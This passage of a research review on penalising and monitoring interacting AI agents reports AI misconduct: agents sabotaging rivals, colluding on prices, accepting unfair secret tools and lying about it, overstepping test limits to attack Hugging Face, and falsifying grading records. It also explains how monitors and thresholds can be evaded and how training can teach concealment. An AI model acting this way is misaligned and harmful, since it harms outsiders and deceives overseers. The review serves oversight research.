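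Yang and colleagues' marketplace penalty used that kind of forgiveness and spared honest sellers. Under a standard reputation rule without forgiveness, based on the same formula as Ye and Steinhardt's fourth rule, honest sellers lost 4% of their sales. A dishonest seller could in theory exploit the forgiveness by lying just little enough to escape a penalty, but Yang and colleagues calculated that this would mislead only 2.3% of buyers. Language models told to try this misjudged how much they could lie. Between 47% and 77% of the features they added were invented, and their reputations collapsed.

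Ye and Steinhardt's experiment does not test leniency towards the original violations, because all five rules remove an agent after a single confirmed violation. It also provides little evidence about deterring false reports. The reputation rules work by ignoring unreliable reporters rather than discouraging them. Agents can't see their reputations or learn whether the checker upheld their reports, so they can't discover that false reports reduce their influence.

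### Fixed populations and permanent identities

Bad agents made up half the population in the simulations, but they may be far rarer on real platforms. Suppose a rule removes 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents. If 50 of 100 agents are violators, it removes 30 violators and 10 compliant agents, so three quarters of the removals are correct. If only 5 are violators, it removes 3 violators and 19 compliant agents, so 14% of the removals are correct. Fewer bad agents would probably also file fewer false reports, which would protect some compliant agents, but honest mistakes and checker errors would remain.

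Each agent also kept the same training or prompt throughout a run. The researchers did not examine whether good agents began to break rules after seeing others do so, which would be evidence of norm erosion. They did not test bad agents that build a good reputation before exploiting it, though *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) suggests that some agents would do this. It probed language-model sellers for signs that they intended to exploit a reputation system, and every seller planned to take advantage of the market's approaching end, after which a good reputation would be worthless. This probe measured the sellers' plans, not their actions.

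Removal was the only penalty for breaking a rule, so an agent removed by mistake lost all its later rewards. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that platforms could instead suspend agents temporarily or limit how many users see their posts. Wrongly penalized agents would then lose less, but so would agents that broke the rules.

Under escalating weights, one rejected report cuts a new agent's reputation from 2/3 to 1/3, but its operator could return to 2/3 immediately by opening a new account. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation alone can be insufficient in agent markets and that financial penalties can change an agent's incentives. For example, a deposit that an agent forfeits for repeated false reports would make abandoning an account expensive.

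Fake accounts can inflate reputations too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a real registry of AI agents and found feedback from suspected fake accounts. On the Ethereum blockchain, this feedback inflated scores most for agents that offered services, which were the agents customers were most likely to choose. In Ye and Steinhardt's setup, reputations depend on checked reports, which are harder to fake than praise. But an operator with several accounts could let one break a rule so that the others could report it accurately and improve their records.

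Agents that belong to different operators may also work together against outsiders. In *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), 50 language-model agents reviewed one another's papers for ten rounds. Reviewers could sabotage rivals, and ten agents belonged to two rings of five whose members could favor one another's papers. Under two of the rules for accepting papers, ring members using a DeepSeek model sabotaged outsiders at 75% and 80% of opportunities, compared with 12% and 20% for reviewers outside the rings. With a Qwen model, the rates were 30% and 32% for ring members and 13% and 11% for the others.

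A ring that wants as many of its papers accepted as possible has a reason to sabotage outsiders. But ring members still sabotaged outsiders more often when the agents pursued only their own success (39% against 12% with DeepSeek, and 26% against 15% with Qwen). A simple numerical program with the same goal did not show this difference, so the models seem to favor their own group more than their incentives justify. This is a problem for a platform that adds up the reputations of an agent's accusers, because a ring can look like several independent witnesses. Ye and Steinhardt's reputation rules require a check before removing anyone, so a ring would also have to mislead the checker, or benefit from its mistakes, to remove an honest rival.

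## Agents in conflict with no active referee

Ye and Steinhardt's agents could report a rival to a platform that would act on the report. Agents that share a computer or a market often have no such overseer, as in Emergence World, where an attack carried no automatic penalty. Experiments without enforcement provide a baseline for judging leniency, because a very lenient overseer should produce similar results. They can't show how much a strict overseer would improve on that baseline.

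### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on one piece of software. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. All three had enough control over the shared computer to stop the others' work. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

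Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, disguised their own work as a rival's and wrote increasingly aggressive software to automate the sabotage. Their instructions conflicted, but nobody had asked them to harm one another. Feuds between tit-for-tat players can start the same way, when one misreads another's move.

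Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to settle the conflict |
| Unresolved | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never ended, and dozens were unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours. Agents that reached a truce often removed their sabotage, left written apologies and asked a human to decide.

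Classifying episodes by how they ended misses some of the harm, because an episode counts as a truce even if one agent first locked the others out. Mythos agents often did this before reversing it and negotiating. Anthropic also warns that more capable models can use force more quickly.

Anthropic suspects the older models escalated because they did not consider the other agents' goals. If so, telling each agent about the others' instructions might prevent more sabotage than threatening a penalty, but the experiment tested neither. The agents in each episode were copies of one model, which may have helped them understand one another. Agents from competing firms might find a truce harder to reach.

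In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. One agent was working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, and expected to win. In its reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It then looked for measures that would seem neutral to the other agents but favor Rust, and reminded itself not to let that motive show. The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions.

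The contest ended the sabotage, but the users of the losing agents had no say in it. An overseer could have asked all three users which language they wanted, or at least chosen the measures itself.

### Agreements that harm outsiders

Agents can also cooperate at the expense of people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product in a Bertrand game, a standard model of price competition. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Since buyers prefer the cheapest seller, competing sellers should undercut one another until the price is close to wholesale. When the agents had a private channel, they instead agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

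Public prices can help sellers enforce such an agreement. Suppose four sellers each pay 10 a unit, and 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller. At a shared price of 15, every seller earns 125 a round. A seller that drops to 14 wins all the customers and earns 400, but the others see the new price. If they respond by cutting theirs to 10, nobody earns anything, and by the third round of the price war the seller that cut its price first has lost more than the extra 275 it gained.

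However, sellers with equal costs would also end up at the same price if they competed, so matching prices don't prove collusion. Collusion would push prices well above the wholesale level, but Anthropic doesn't say how high they were in the version without messages. Copies of one model may also choose the same price because they reason alike. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time independently gave part of a project the same name.

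This similarity makes norm erosion harder to detect. If a hundred copies of a model break a rule in the same hour, they may have imitated one another, or they may all have responded in the same way to the same situation. Publicly punishing the first offender could stop the violations if they spread by imitation. Otherwise, the overseer would have to change the situation or the model.

A platform that relies on its agents to report violations is also unlikely to hear about a cartel, since every member profits from it.

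### Offers of an unfair advantage

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would knowingly join an unfair alliance. It used two four-player games. In the first, Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and state what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. The second was a text version of the cleaning game that researchers use with reinforcement-learning agents.

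The researchers offered agents a private channel to one other player, or secret strategy hints for the two of them. In the standard offer, they told agents that the tool was unfair to the other players, and agents could refuse it without penalty. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused these offers, but they accepted between 49% and 100% of offers when the researchers described the same tools neutrally.

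Other versions of the offer raised ethical concerns, either alone or with a warning of possible consequences such as disqualification or lost points. The table shows how often agents accepted.

| Model | Channel, ethical concerns | Channel, with penalty warning | Hints, ethical concerns | Hints, with penalty warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 42% | 83% | 52% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95% | 51% | 100% | 65% |
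| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62% | 33% | 55% | 35% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| Eight other models | 0–3% | 0% | 0–16% | 0% |

The ethical concerns alone led most models to refuse, without any threat of penalties. The penalty warning had a large effect on the three small models that had mostly ignored those concerns. But Mixtral went from never accepting the hints to accepting them about half the time once the offer mentioned penalties. This is only weak evidence that the warning backfired, because Mixtral's rate varied widely between batches of offers. Some of Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing assistants also complied less when they learned of a weak fine.

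Zeng and Rudzicz also told four newer models whether an outside evaluator could see their decision. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted openly unfair hints 68% of the time when told that nobody could see its choice, and 36% when told that someone could. It accepted every neutrally worded offer in both conditions, so observation made it more cautious only when the offer made clear that the tool was unfair. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including one that could not see its choice.

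The researchers later asked agents that had accepted a secret tool whether they had taken it. The agents denied taking it in 72 of 456 cases, almost always when the questioner could not check the record. A threatened penalty of 10 points did not consistently make denials more common. An overseer should therefore check its own logs instead of asking agents what they did.

The researchers tested the tools only in small models, over three sets of games. In Liar's Bar, challenges are the only check on false claims, so allies who don't challenge each other are lenient enforcers. With the private channel, allies' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points a game. Their rate of false claims rose only from 44% to 51%, so most of their gain seems to have come from getting away with false claims more often, not from making more of them.

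### Rules that coding agents make for themselves

Agents without an overseer sometimes create their own rules. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate programming tasks but only one machine to run code on. In the basic version, each agent had 25 minutes of working time per task and 1,000 credits to bid for time on the machine. Before each allocation, the agents announced their bids, had the chance to exchange private messages, and then voted on the order of use. The researchers told them to decide mainly by the bids but left any further rules to them.

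The agents soon added rules of their own. One proposed settling ties by task number, and another later cited this as the established rule. Some agents gave up a good place in the queue to keep an earlier promise or to help a rival that was about to run out of time. Kumar and colleagues used language models to classify the agents' messages in more than 1,500 task attempts. The table shows the percentage of negotiation rounds that contained each behavior during the agents' first task.

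| Model | Returning favors | Protecting a reputation | Making rules | Forming coalitions | Excluding others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 30 | 19 | 14 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 6 | 5 | 27 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

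The smaller and older models mostly relied on simple conventions, such as letting the shortest job go first. The models that made deals needed to remember earlier rounds. Without that memory, GLM-5.3 stopped returning favors, forming coalitions and mentioning reputations. An operator that clears its agents' memory to save money may therefore remove an informal restraint on their behavior.

The coalitions that excluded other agents gave the machine to a favored agent even when others had similar requests. If smaller models can't join such coalitions, customers who use cheaper agents could be at a disadvantage on shared systems.

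Many arrangements did not last. In later tasks, agents abandoned some alliances and began to outbid one another. The report each agent wrote after a task may have contributed, because it encouraged the agent to drop any strategy that had not led to a finished program. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether agents would punish those that broke a deal, so it isn't clear whether enforcement would have preserved the arrangements. They also did not establish whether the arrangements helped agents finish more work.

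### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in July 2026 show agents acting together against outsiders while oversight was weak. In the first, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. METR, a research organisation, investigated at OpenAI's premises and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

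OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had seen warnings before the agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents gaining forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led responders to a similar board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Heavy activity by the agents caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI took the affected system offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The agents had a new board the next day. They attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full abilities.

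OpenAI's oversight was lenient in more than one way. In June, staff knew about a violation and let the agents continue, and in July they missed the new violations for more than a week.

The agents on the July board could not read about this earlier tolerance, because OpenAI had erased the old messages. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that had been in training while earlier boards and forbidden internet access were available. If using them had helped the model complete its tasks, training would have rewarded that use. Tolerated violations could then have affected later agents that never saw them, though this explanation has not been established.

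METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but expected it to help the group. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes one agent that decided to continue because its peers were doing the same.

Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The 533 that joined were therefore probably more willing to break rules than the tens of thousands that never did, so what looks like norm erosion may partly reflect which agents joined. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group, but at least one refused to participate because it judged the activity malicious, according to an excerpt from *Brief independent investigation of agents’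 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The agents also made rules for their shared projects. They could place a hold on a file or veto a plan. One agent waited for a file's absent owner, announced a countdown and acted only after nobody objected. Another allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan. Nobody enforced the holds, and some agents ignored them.

Fear of a strict overseer seems to have made the agents' conduct worse. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks as intended, but they expected a grader to read their records and disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers. They instead spent days trying to find out how the grading worked and how to falsify their records, which led to the attack. Becker's condition assumes that an agent can choose to comply.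 For agents with impossible tasks, complying meant certain failure, so the threat of disqualification gave them little reason to stop cheating and a reason to hide it.

METR's account has its own limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, which were extremely long. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

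### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behavior in its own cybersecurity test later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 committed 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. Mythos 5 almost always made peace in Anthropic's experiment, so a model that settles conflicts with its own copies may still harm outsiders.

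AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. A general security alert exposed the activity on July 28, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. But the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior, since agents also went beyond the intended scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

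One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, along with directions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Removing the accounts after the first run would have prevented this reuse, even if AISI had never penalised an agent.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in these and similar incidents. That fits AISI's case better than OpenAI's, where staff received an alert in June and let the test continue.

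Neither incident shows what the same agents would have done under a stricter overseer. The agents in OpenAI's test also weren't rivals, since one agent's success did not hurt the others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Faster detection would probably have limited the harm in both cases by letting staff stop the agents sooner. It is a separate question whether the agents would have broken fewer rules if they had expected staff to intervene. Answering it would require running the same test with and without a warning that staff would intervene.

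## Monitoring many interacting agents in practice

OpenAI and AISI noticed their agents' attacks only after outsiders had become targets. An operator with thousands of agents can't have people read everything they do, so it needs automated monitors. It must decide how suspicious an action has to look before a monitor flags it.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, and 50 of them break a rule. A monitor that detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of permitted actions raises 45 true flags and 199 false ones. Fewer than one flag in five is correct, because permitted actions far outnumber violations.

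The next table shows what might happen if the operator demanded stronger or weaker evidence for a flag.

| Evidence required | Violations detected | Permitted actions flagged | True flags | False flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 0.1% | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Moderate | 90% | 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Weak | 98% | 10% | 49 | 995 | 5% |

Lowering the required evidence from strong to moderate catches 15 more violations, with about 13 extra false alarms for each. Lowering it from moderate to weak catches only 4 more, with 199 extra false alarms for each. If a missed violation does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, requiring strong evidence does the least total harm. If it does 50 times as much, moderate evidence is the best standard, and if it does 500 times as much, weak evidence is. A platform might therefore require strong evidence before acting on an exaggerated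 advert but only weak evidence before acting on an attempt to steal passwords.

If the platform automatically punishes every flagged agent, the strictest setting deters no better than the middle one. Breaking a rule raises the chance of a penalty from 2% to 90% at the middle setting, which requires moderate evidence, and from 10% to 98% at the strictest, which requires only weak evidence. The increase is 88 percentage points in both cases, and by Stigler's argument about punishing the innocent, only this increase deters. Human reviewers could dismiss the false flags, but they would have to read 1,044 flags a day at the strictest setting, compared with 244 at the middle one.

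### When copies misbehave together

Suppose the review team can handle 250 flags a day, just enough for the moderate setting. Suppose also that all the agents are copies of one model, and they commit 1,000 violations on one day and none on the next 19, still an average of 50 a day. On the bad day, the monitor flags 900 violations and 180 permitted actions. If the team reviews 250 of these flags at random, it catches about 208 violations. If the violations had been spread evenly over the 20 days, it would have caught 900.

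The chance of catching a violation drops from 90% to 21% on the day when violations are most common, which could push the population past the tipping point in Kleiman's model. But violations by copies also tend to look alike, so software could group similar flags and let a reviewer check a sample before blocking the action for every copy. This would save time, but one mistaken decision could affect hundreds of innocent agents.

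*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If flags exceed that limit, the operator should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Otherwise tired reviewers start approving requests by reflex, and oversight becomes lenient without anyone deciding that it should. The framework also suggests slipping known violations into the queue to measure how many the reviewers miss.

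### Governance graphs

Some researchers want to make penalties more predictable. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training and written instructions can't guarantee good behavior, because capable agents may pursue goals their developers never intended. They propose shaping agents' incentives from outside through a governance graph, which defines who can act, what the overseer can observe, which actions are penalized and how the overseer records evidence.

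Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested such a graph on agents that tend to collude, in a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*. Two language-model agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products. Each round, they chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents could not communicate, but they could collude by each specialising in a different product.

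Under the governance graph, a program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. An offending firm received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for the round, and in the worst cases a temporary suspension. Penalties could expire, and two rounds of improved behavior earned a credit that reduced a fine. In a second condition, the agents' prompts prohibited collusion but nobody enforced the ban. The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in mixed pairs.

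| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% | 79,829 |
| Written ban only | 44.4% | 68.9% | 76,711 |
| Governance graph | 5.6% | 24.4% | 66,815 |

The unenforced ban made no reliable difference to collusion, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, mostly through mild penalties, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. The software blocked another 244 suspension requests because the firms had not coordinated with their rivals for long enough. The researchers also set the detector to avoid false alarms, accepting that it would miss some early collusion. Oversight can therefore start leniently and still work, provided that penalties follow reliably and grow.

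The researchers justify their penalties with a version of Becker's condition. Suppose a firm earns 1,300 a round by colluding and 1,000 by competing. A 35% fine costs it 455, so the detector has to catch it at least 66% of the time to cancel the 300 gain from colluding. A 75% fine lowers the required detection rate to 31%, and a 100% fine lowers it to 23%. Escalating fines can thus make up for a cautious detector, as long as offenders can't escape their record of past violations.

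The detector checked for specialisation and market dominance, which the researchers also used to measure collusion. Agents could have avoided that pattern while still restricting output to keep prices high. Total profit was 16% lower than with no rules, but part of that drop was the fines, so it is unclear how much customers would have gained. Agents also received a notice every round describing what the overseer was monitoring and how to return to good standing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this advice from the effect of the fines. The experiment also included only two firms, so the overseer never had to work out which members of a large group were colluding.

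### Penalties in proportion to suspicion

A fixed threshold lets agents do harm just below it. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose giving each interaction a probability of being beneficial instead of labelling it good or bad. Their program estimates this probability from signals such as progress on the task, the amount of rework and rejections by a checker. The overseer can then charge agents for expected harm:

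charge = ρ × (1 − p) × h

Here p is the probability that the interaction is beneficial, h is the damage if it is harmful, and ρ is the share of the damage charged to the agent. If p is 0.6, h is 2 and ρ is 0.3, the charge is 0.24. A system that flagged only interactions with p below 0.5 would charge nothing for this interaction.

This removes the safe zone below the threshold, but it also penalizes honest agents whenever their work looks doubtful. Grechenig and colleagues advised against this kind of small penalty on weak evidence. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their method needs calibration against human judgments. Without that calibration, the method could penalize agents for harm they are not causing.

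The simulations also tested interventions that still use a threshold. One temporarily freezes an agent when its interactions look too harmful on average.

| Average chance of harm that triggers a freeze | Chance of harm in accepted interactions | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.5% | 38 |
| 35% | 30.0% | 109 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 144 |
| 65% | 32.7% | 147 |
| 80% | 32.7% | 147 |

Interactions were about as harmful under the strictest threshold as under the most lenient one, and the strictest threshold destroyed roughly three quarters of the welfare. A likely reason is that even ordinary interactions had about a 30% chance of being harmful, so a 20% threshold froze many ordinary agents.

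Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict governance cut welfare by 40% without improving safety, but the strict and ungoverned simulations had different agents and payoffs, so this is not a fair comparison. Their tests that changed one setting at a time are fairer. Raising the share of audited interactions from zero to 50% barely changed the level of harm. Charging agents for all expected harm left harm at 31.5%, while welfare fell from 262 to −68.

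Most of these agents followed fixed scripts and could not change their behavior after a penalty, so the simulations show the downside of penalties that deter nobody, but not whether penalties would deter agents that can adapt. In a companion simulation, the same charge worked better when agents also adjusted which interactions they accepted, with harm falling by 34% and welfare more than doubling.

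### Paying agents to monitor one another

An overseer can also pay agents to report violations. Hammond and colleagues recommend scaling up methods in which agents give one another incentives, so that they work with current models. In a simple scheme, the platform pays a reward r for each report it upholds and takes a deposit d for each one it rejects. An agent that is right with probability q gains by reporting when

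q × r > (1 − q) × d

If the reward and the deposit are both 10, the agent should report when it is more than 50% sure. If the deposit rises to 40, it should wait until it is more than 80% sure. A larger deposit, like a higher monitor threshold, protects innocent agents but leaves more violations unreported. Competition can lead agents to report when they are less sure. If a successful report also wins the reporter customers worth 5 points, it needs to be only 40% sure with a deposit of 10.

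The reward for reporting a violation must also be smaller than the penalty for committing it. If a platform pays 10 for a report but fines the offender 8, an operator with two accounts can earn 2 by having one break a rule and the other report it. A platform that keeps its fines low therefore can't offer large rewards.

That makes cartels harder to expose. In the earlier example of four colluding sellers, one that expected to go on earning 125 a round for another 20 rounds would need a reward of more than 2,500 to give up the agreement. Competition authorities use a cheaper method. They waive the usual penalty for the first cartel member that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. This leniency towards one offender can make enforcement stricter for the group.

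The evidence for paid monitoring is mixed. Payment worked for the simple learning agents studied by Dasgupta and Musolesi and by Köster and colleagues, but in both studies the simulation itself identified the violators. Payment worked less well for the language models in Ng and Shen's market, where the complaints court also paid victims for valid complaints.

### Responsibility and intervention

The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues sets out who can intervene, but leaves each organisation to weigh the risks and does not recommend a particular level of strictness. A company that runs all the agents can stop any of them. When several organisations share a platform, each controls only its own agents, and the platform's terms have to cover the rest. On the open internet, no authority can order every agent to stop. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded the framework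 but has not committed to following it.

For shared platforms, the framework suggests using automatic circuit breakers that slow or halt agents when, for example, they use too much of a common resource, and keeping the exact triggers secret so that agents can't plan around them. In a governance graph, by contrast, all the rules are public. This makes penalties predictable and lets outsiders check that the overseer follows its own rules, but it also lets agents see how much they can get away with. An overseer could publish the penalties and keep some of the detection thresholds private.

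Operators may not volunteer for strict monitoring when they profit from violations. According to the framework, successful collusion benefits the firms that run the agents, so the shared agreement has to make monitoring compulsory.

If overseers intervene late, a penalty may not repair the damage. The framework describes an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In 2025 one agent invented a contact list of 93 people, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The organisers banned the first agent after months of such inventions. An earlier ban might have prevented the incident, but once the file existed, banning the agent would not have stopped the others from trusting the file. The framework suggests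 labelling shared files with their author and the evidence behind them.

This framework and the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation both warn that responsibility for harm can be hard to assign, because records may be incomplete or the harm may result from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues recommend naming a responsible person or role in advance, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a single culprit. Hammond and colleagues call for research on legal liability for harm that no single AI system caused, and suggest drawing on the regulation of financial markets. They also warn that AI systems assigned to check one another may collude.

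### Models as overseers

AI overseers can read far more than human reviewers, but some models are harsh when given authority. In one simulated office, six models each depended on a subordinate agent that politely refused to complete a small task. The models could ask again, apply pressure or report the failure. Four models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek threatened the subordinate's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, while two Claude models almost never did. In another version, the researchers scored the pressure without showing the models the scale. There, calling the four models managers instead of peers raised the number of such threats from 109 to 166 in 240 conversations.

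Some of these models also barely distinguished good excuses from bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro escalated to existential threats every time, even when the subordinate had a genuine scheduling conflict. But an instruction not to coerce eliminated the threats in all six models, so an operator can change this behavior with a sentence. The experiment measured threats, not penalties, and the subordinate had only refused a request, so the results don't show how these models would punish a rule-breaker. Newer models may also behave differently.

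The same experiment raises doubts about what AI managers tell their operators. When Grok 4.3 and Gemini had no way to report failure, each falsely claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations. When they could report failure, Grok never falsely claimed success and Gemini did so once. An AI overseer should therefore have an easy way to report that it could not resolve a case.

Other models err towards leniency, as GPT-5-mini did when judging Ye and Steinhardt's agents and GPT-5.6 Luna did when free-riders offered it bribes. Models used as judges can also favor their own writing, according to research that Reid and colleagues cite. But in the office simulation, Grok and Gemini were no gentler towards copies of themselves.

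Monitors that make the same mistakes may be a greater danger than favoritism. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of violations will get past both. If the second is a copy that makes the same mistakes as the first, 10% will still get past both, so the second monitor adds nothing. Using different models helps only as far as their mistakes differ.

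Automated judges can also penalise good behaviour. In one of Aiersilan and Savitt's experiments, Claude agents told to prioritise safety scored as slightly more harmful than other agents, because the scoring program treated their cautious language as a lack of cooperation. An overseer with that bias would be strictest with the agents most careful to avoid harm.

### Where the penalty should fall

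Researchers disagree about whom to penalise as well as how severely. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues penalise the agent itself, arguing that an overseer doesn't need to know an agent's motives as long as the agent responds to gains and losses. The fall in collusion supports their argument. Reid and colleagues argue that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to agents, whose identities can be short-lived. The disagreement partly reflects different settings. The colluding agents had instructions to seek profit, remembered earlier rounds and could not leave and return under a new name, so fines interfered with their goal. An agent that lacks any of these features has less reason to respond to fines.

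An overseer can instead penalise an agent by restricting its permissions. An agent that has lost access to a payment system can't misuse it, whatever its goals. Restrictions also take effect immediately, and the overseer can reverse them if it has made a mistake, which makes it safer to act on weak evidence. But they also prevent useful work. Reid and colleagues found that companies currently give customer-facing agents very narrow permissions, which makes the agents easier to control but less able to solve problems. Blocking also works only for actions that software can recognise, as in CoordX World.

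If 1,000 agents are copies of one model and share a fault, retraining the model could remove the fault from all of them, whereas penalties would have to be applied to each agent separately. But retraining takes time, and only those who control the model can do it, so a marketplace can't retrain its customers' agents.

Platforms have reason to penalise the operator, which has money to lose, controls the agent and may have profited from the violation. But the platform must first trace the agent to its owner, which isn't always possible. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Penalising an operator is also slow, and an agent can do harm in seconds, so a platform would still need to restrict the agent while it investigates.

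### How penalties in training can teach concealment

Training penalizes only the violations that the overseer detects, so it discourages violations but also rewards any method of avoiding detection that the model happens to try.

Suppose a model gains 5 points for breaking a rule and loses 10 if the overseer detects the violation. The overseer detects 80% of open violations but only 10% of hidden ones, so an open violation loses 3 points on average and a hidden one gains 4. Honest behavior earns nothing extra, so once the model has discovered how to hide a violation, training favors doing so. Doubling the penalty lowers the average for open violations to −11 points, but hidden ones still gain 3. For hidden violations to lose points on average, the penalty would have to exceed 50 points or, with the original penalty, the overseer would have to detect more than half of them.

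Harsher training penalties can make a monitor's reports look better while the model continues to break the rule. Reid and colleagues recommend excluding safety monitors' scores and the content of messages between agents from the training reward. The monitors then remain more useful as evidence, because the model hasn't been trained to satisfy them.

Developers who keep monitor scores out of training give up a direct way of correcting violations they know about. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead propose training agents on feedback from an overseer's cases and sanctions, although they have not tested this. Their overseer judges agents by the quantities they produce, which are harder to disguise than messages or written reasoning, so the risk of concealment may be smaller. Agents could still learn to stay just below its thresholds. Developers who keep monitor scores out of training can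 still use them to find and repair the tasks that reward cheating, such as the impossible ones in OpenAI's hacking test.
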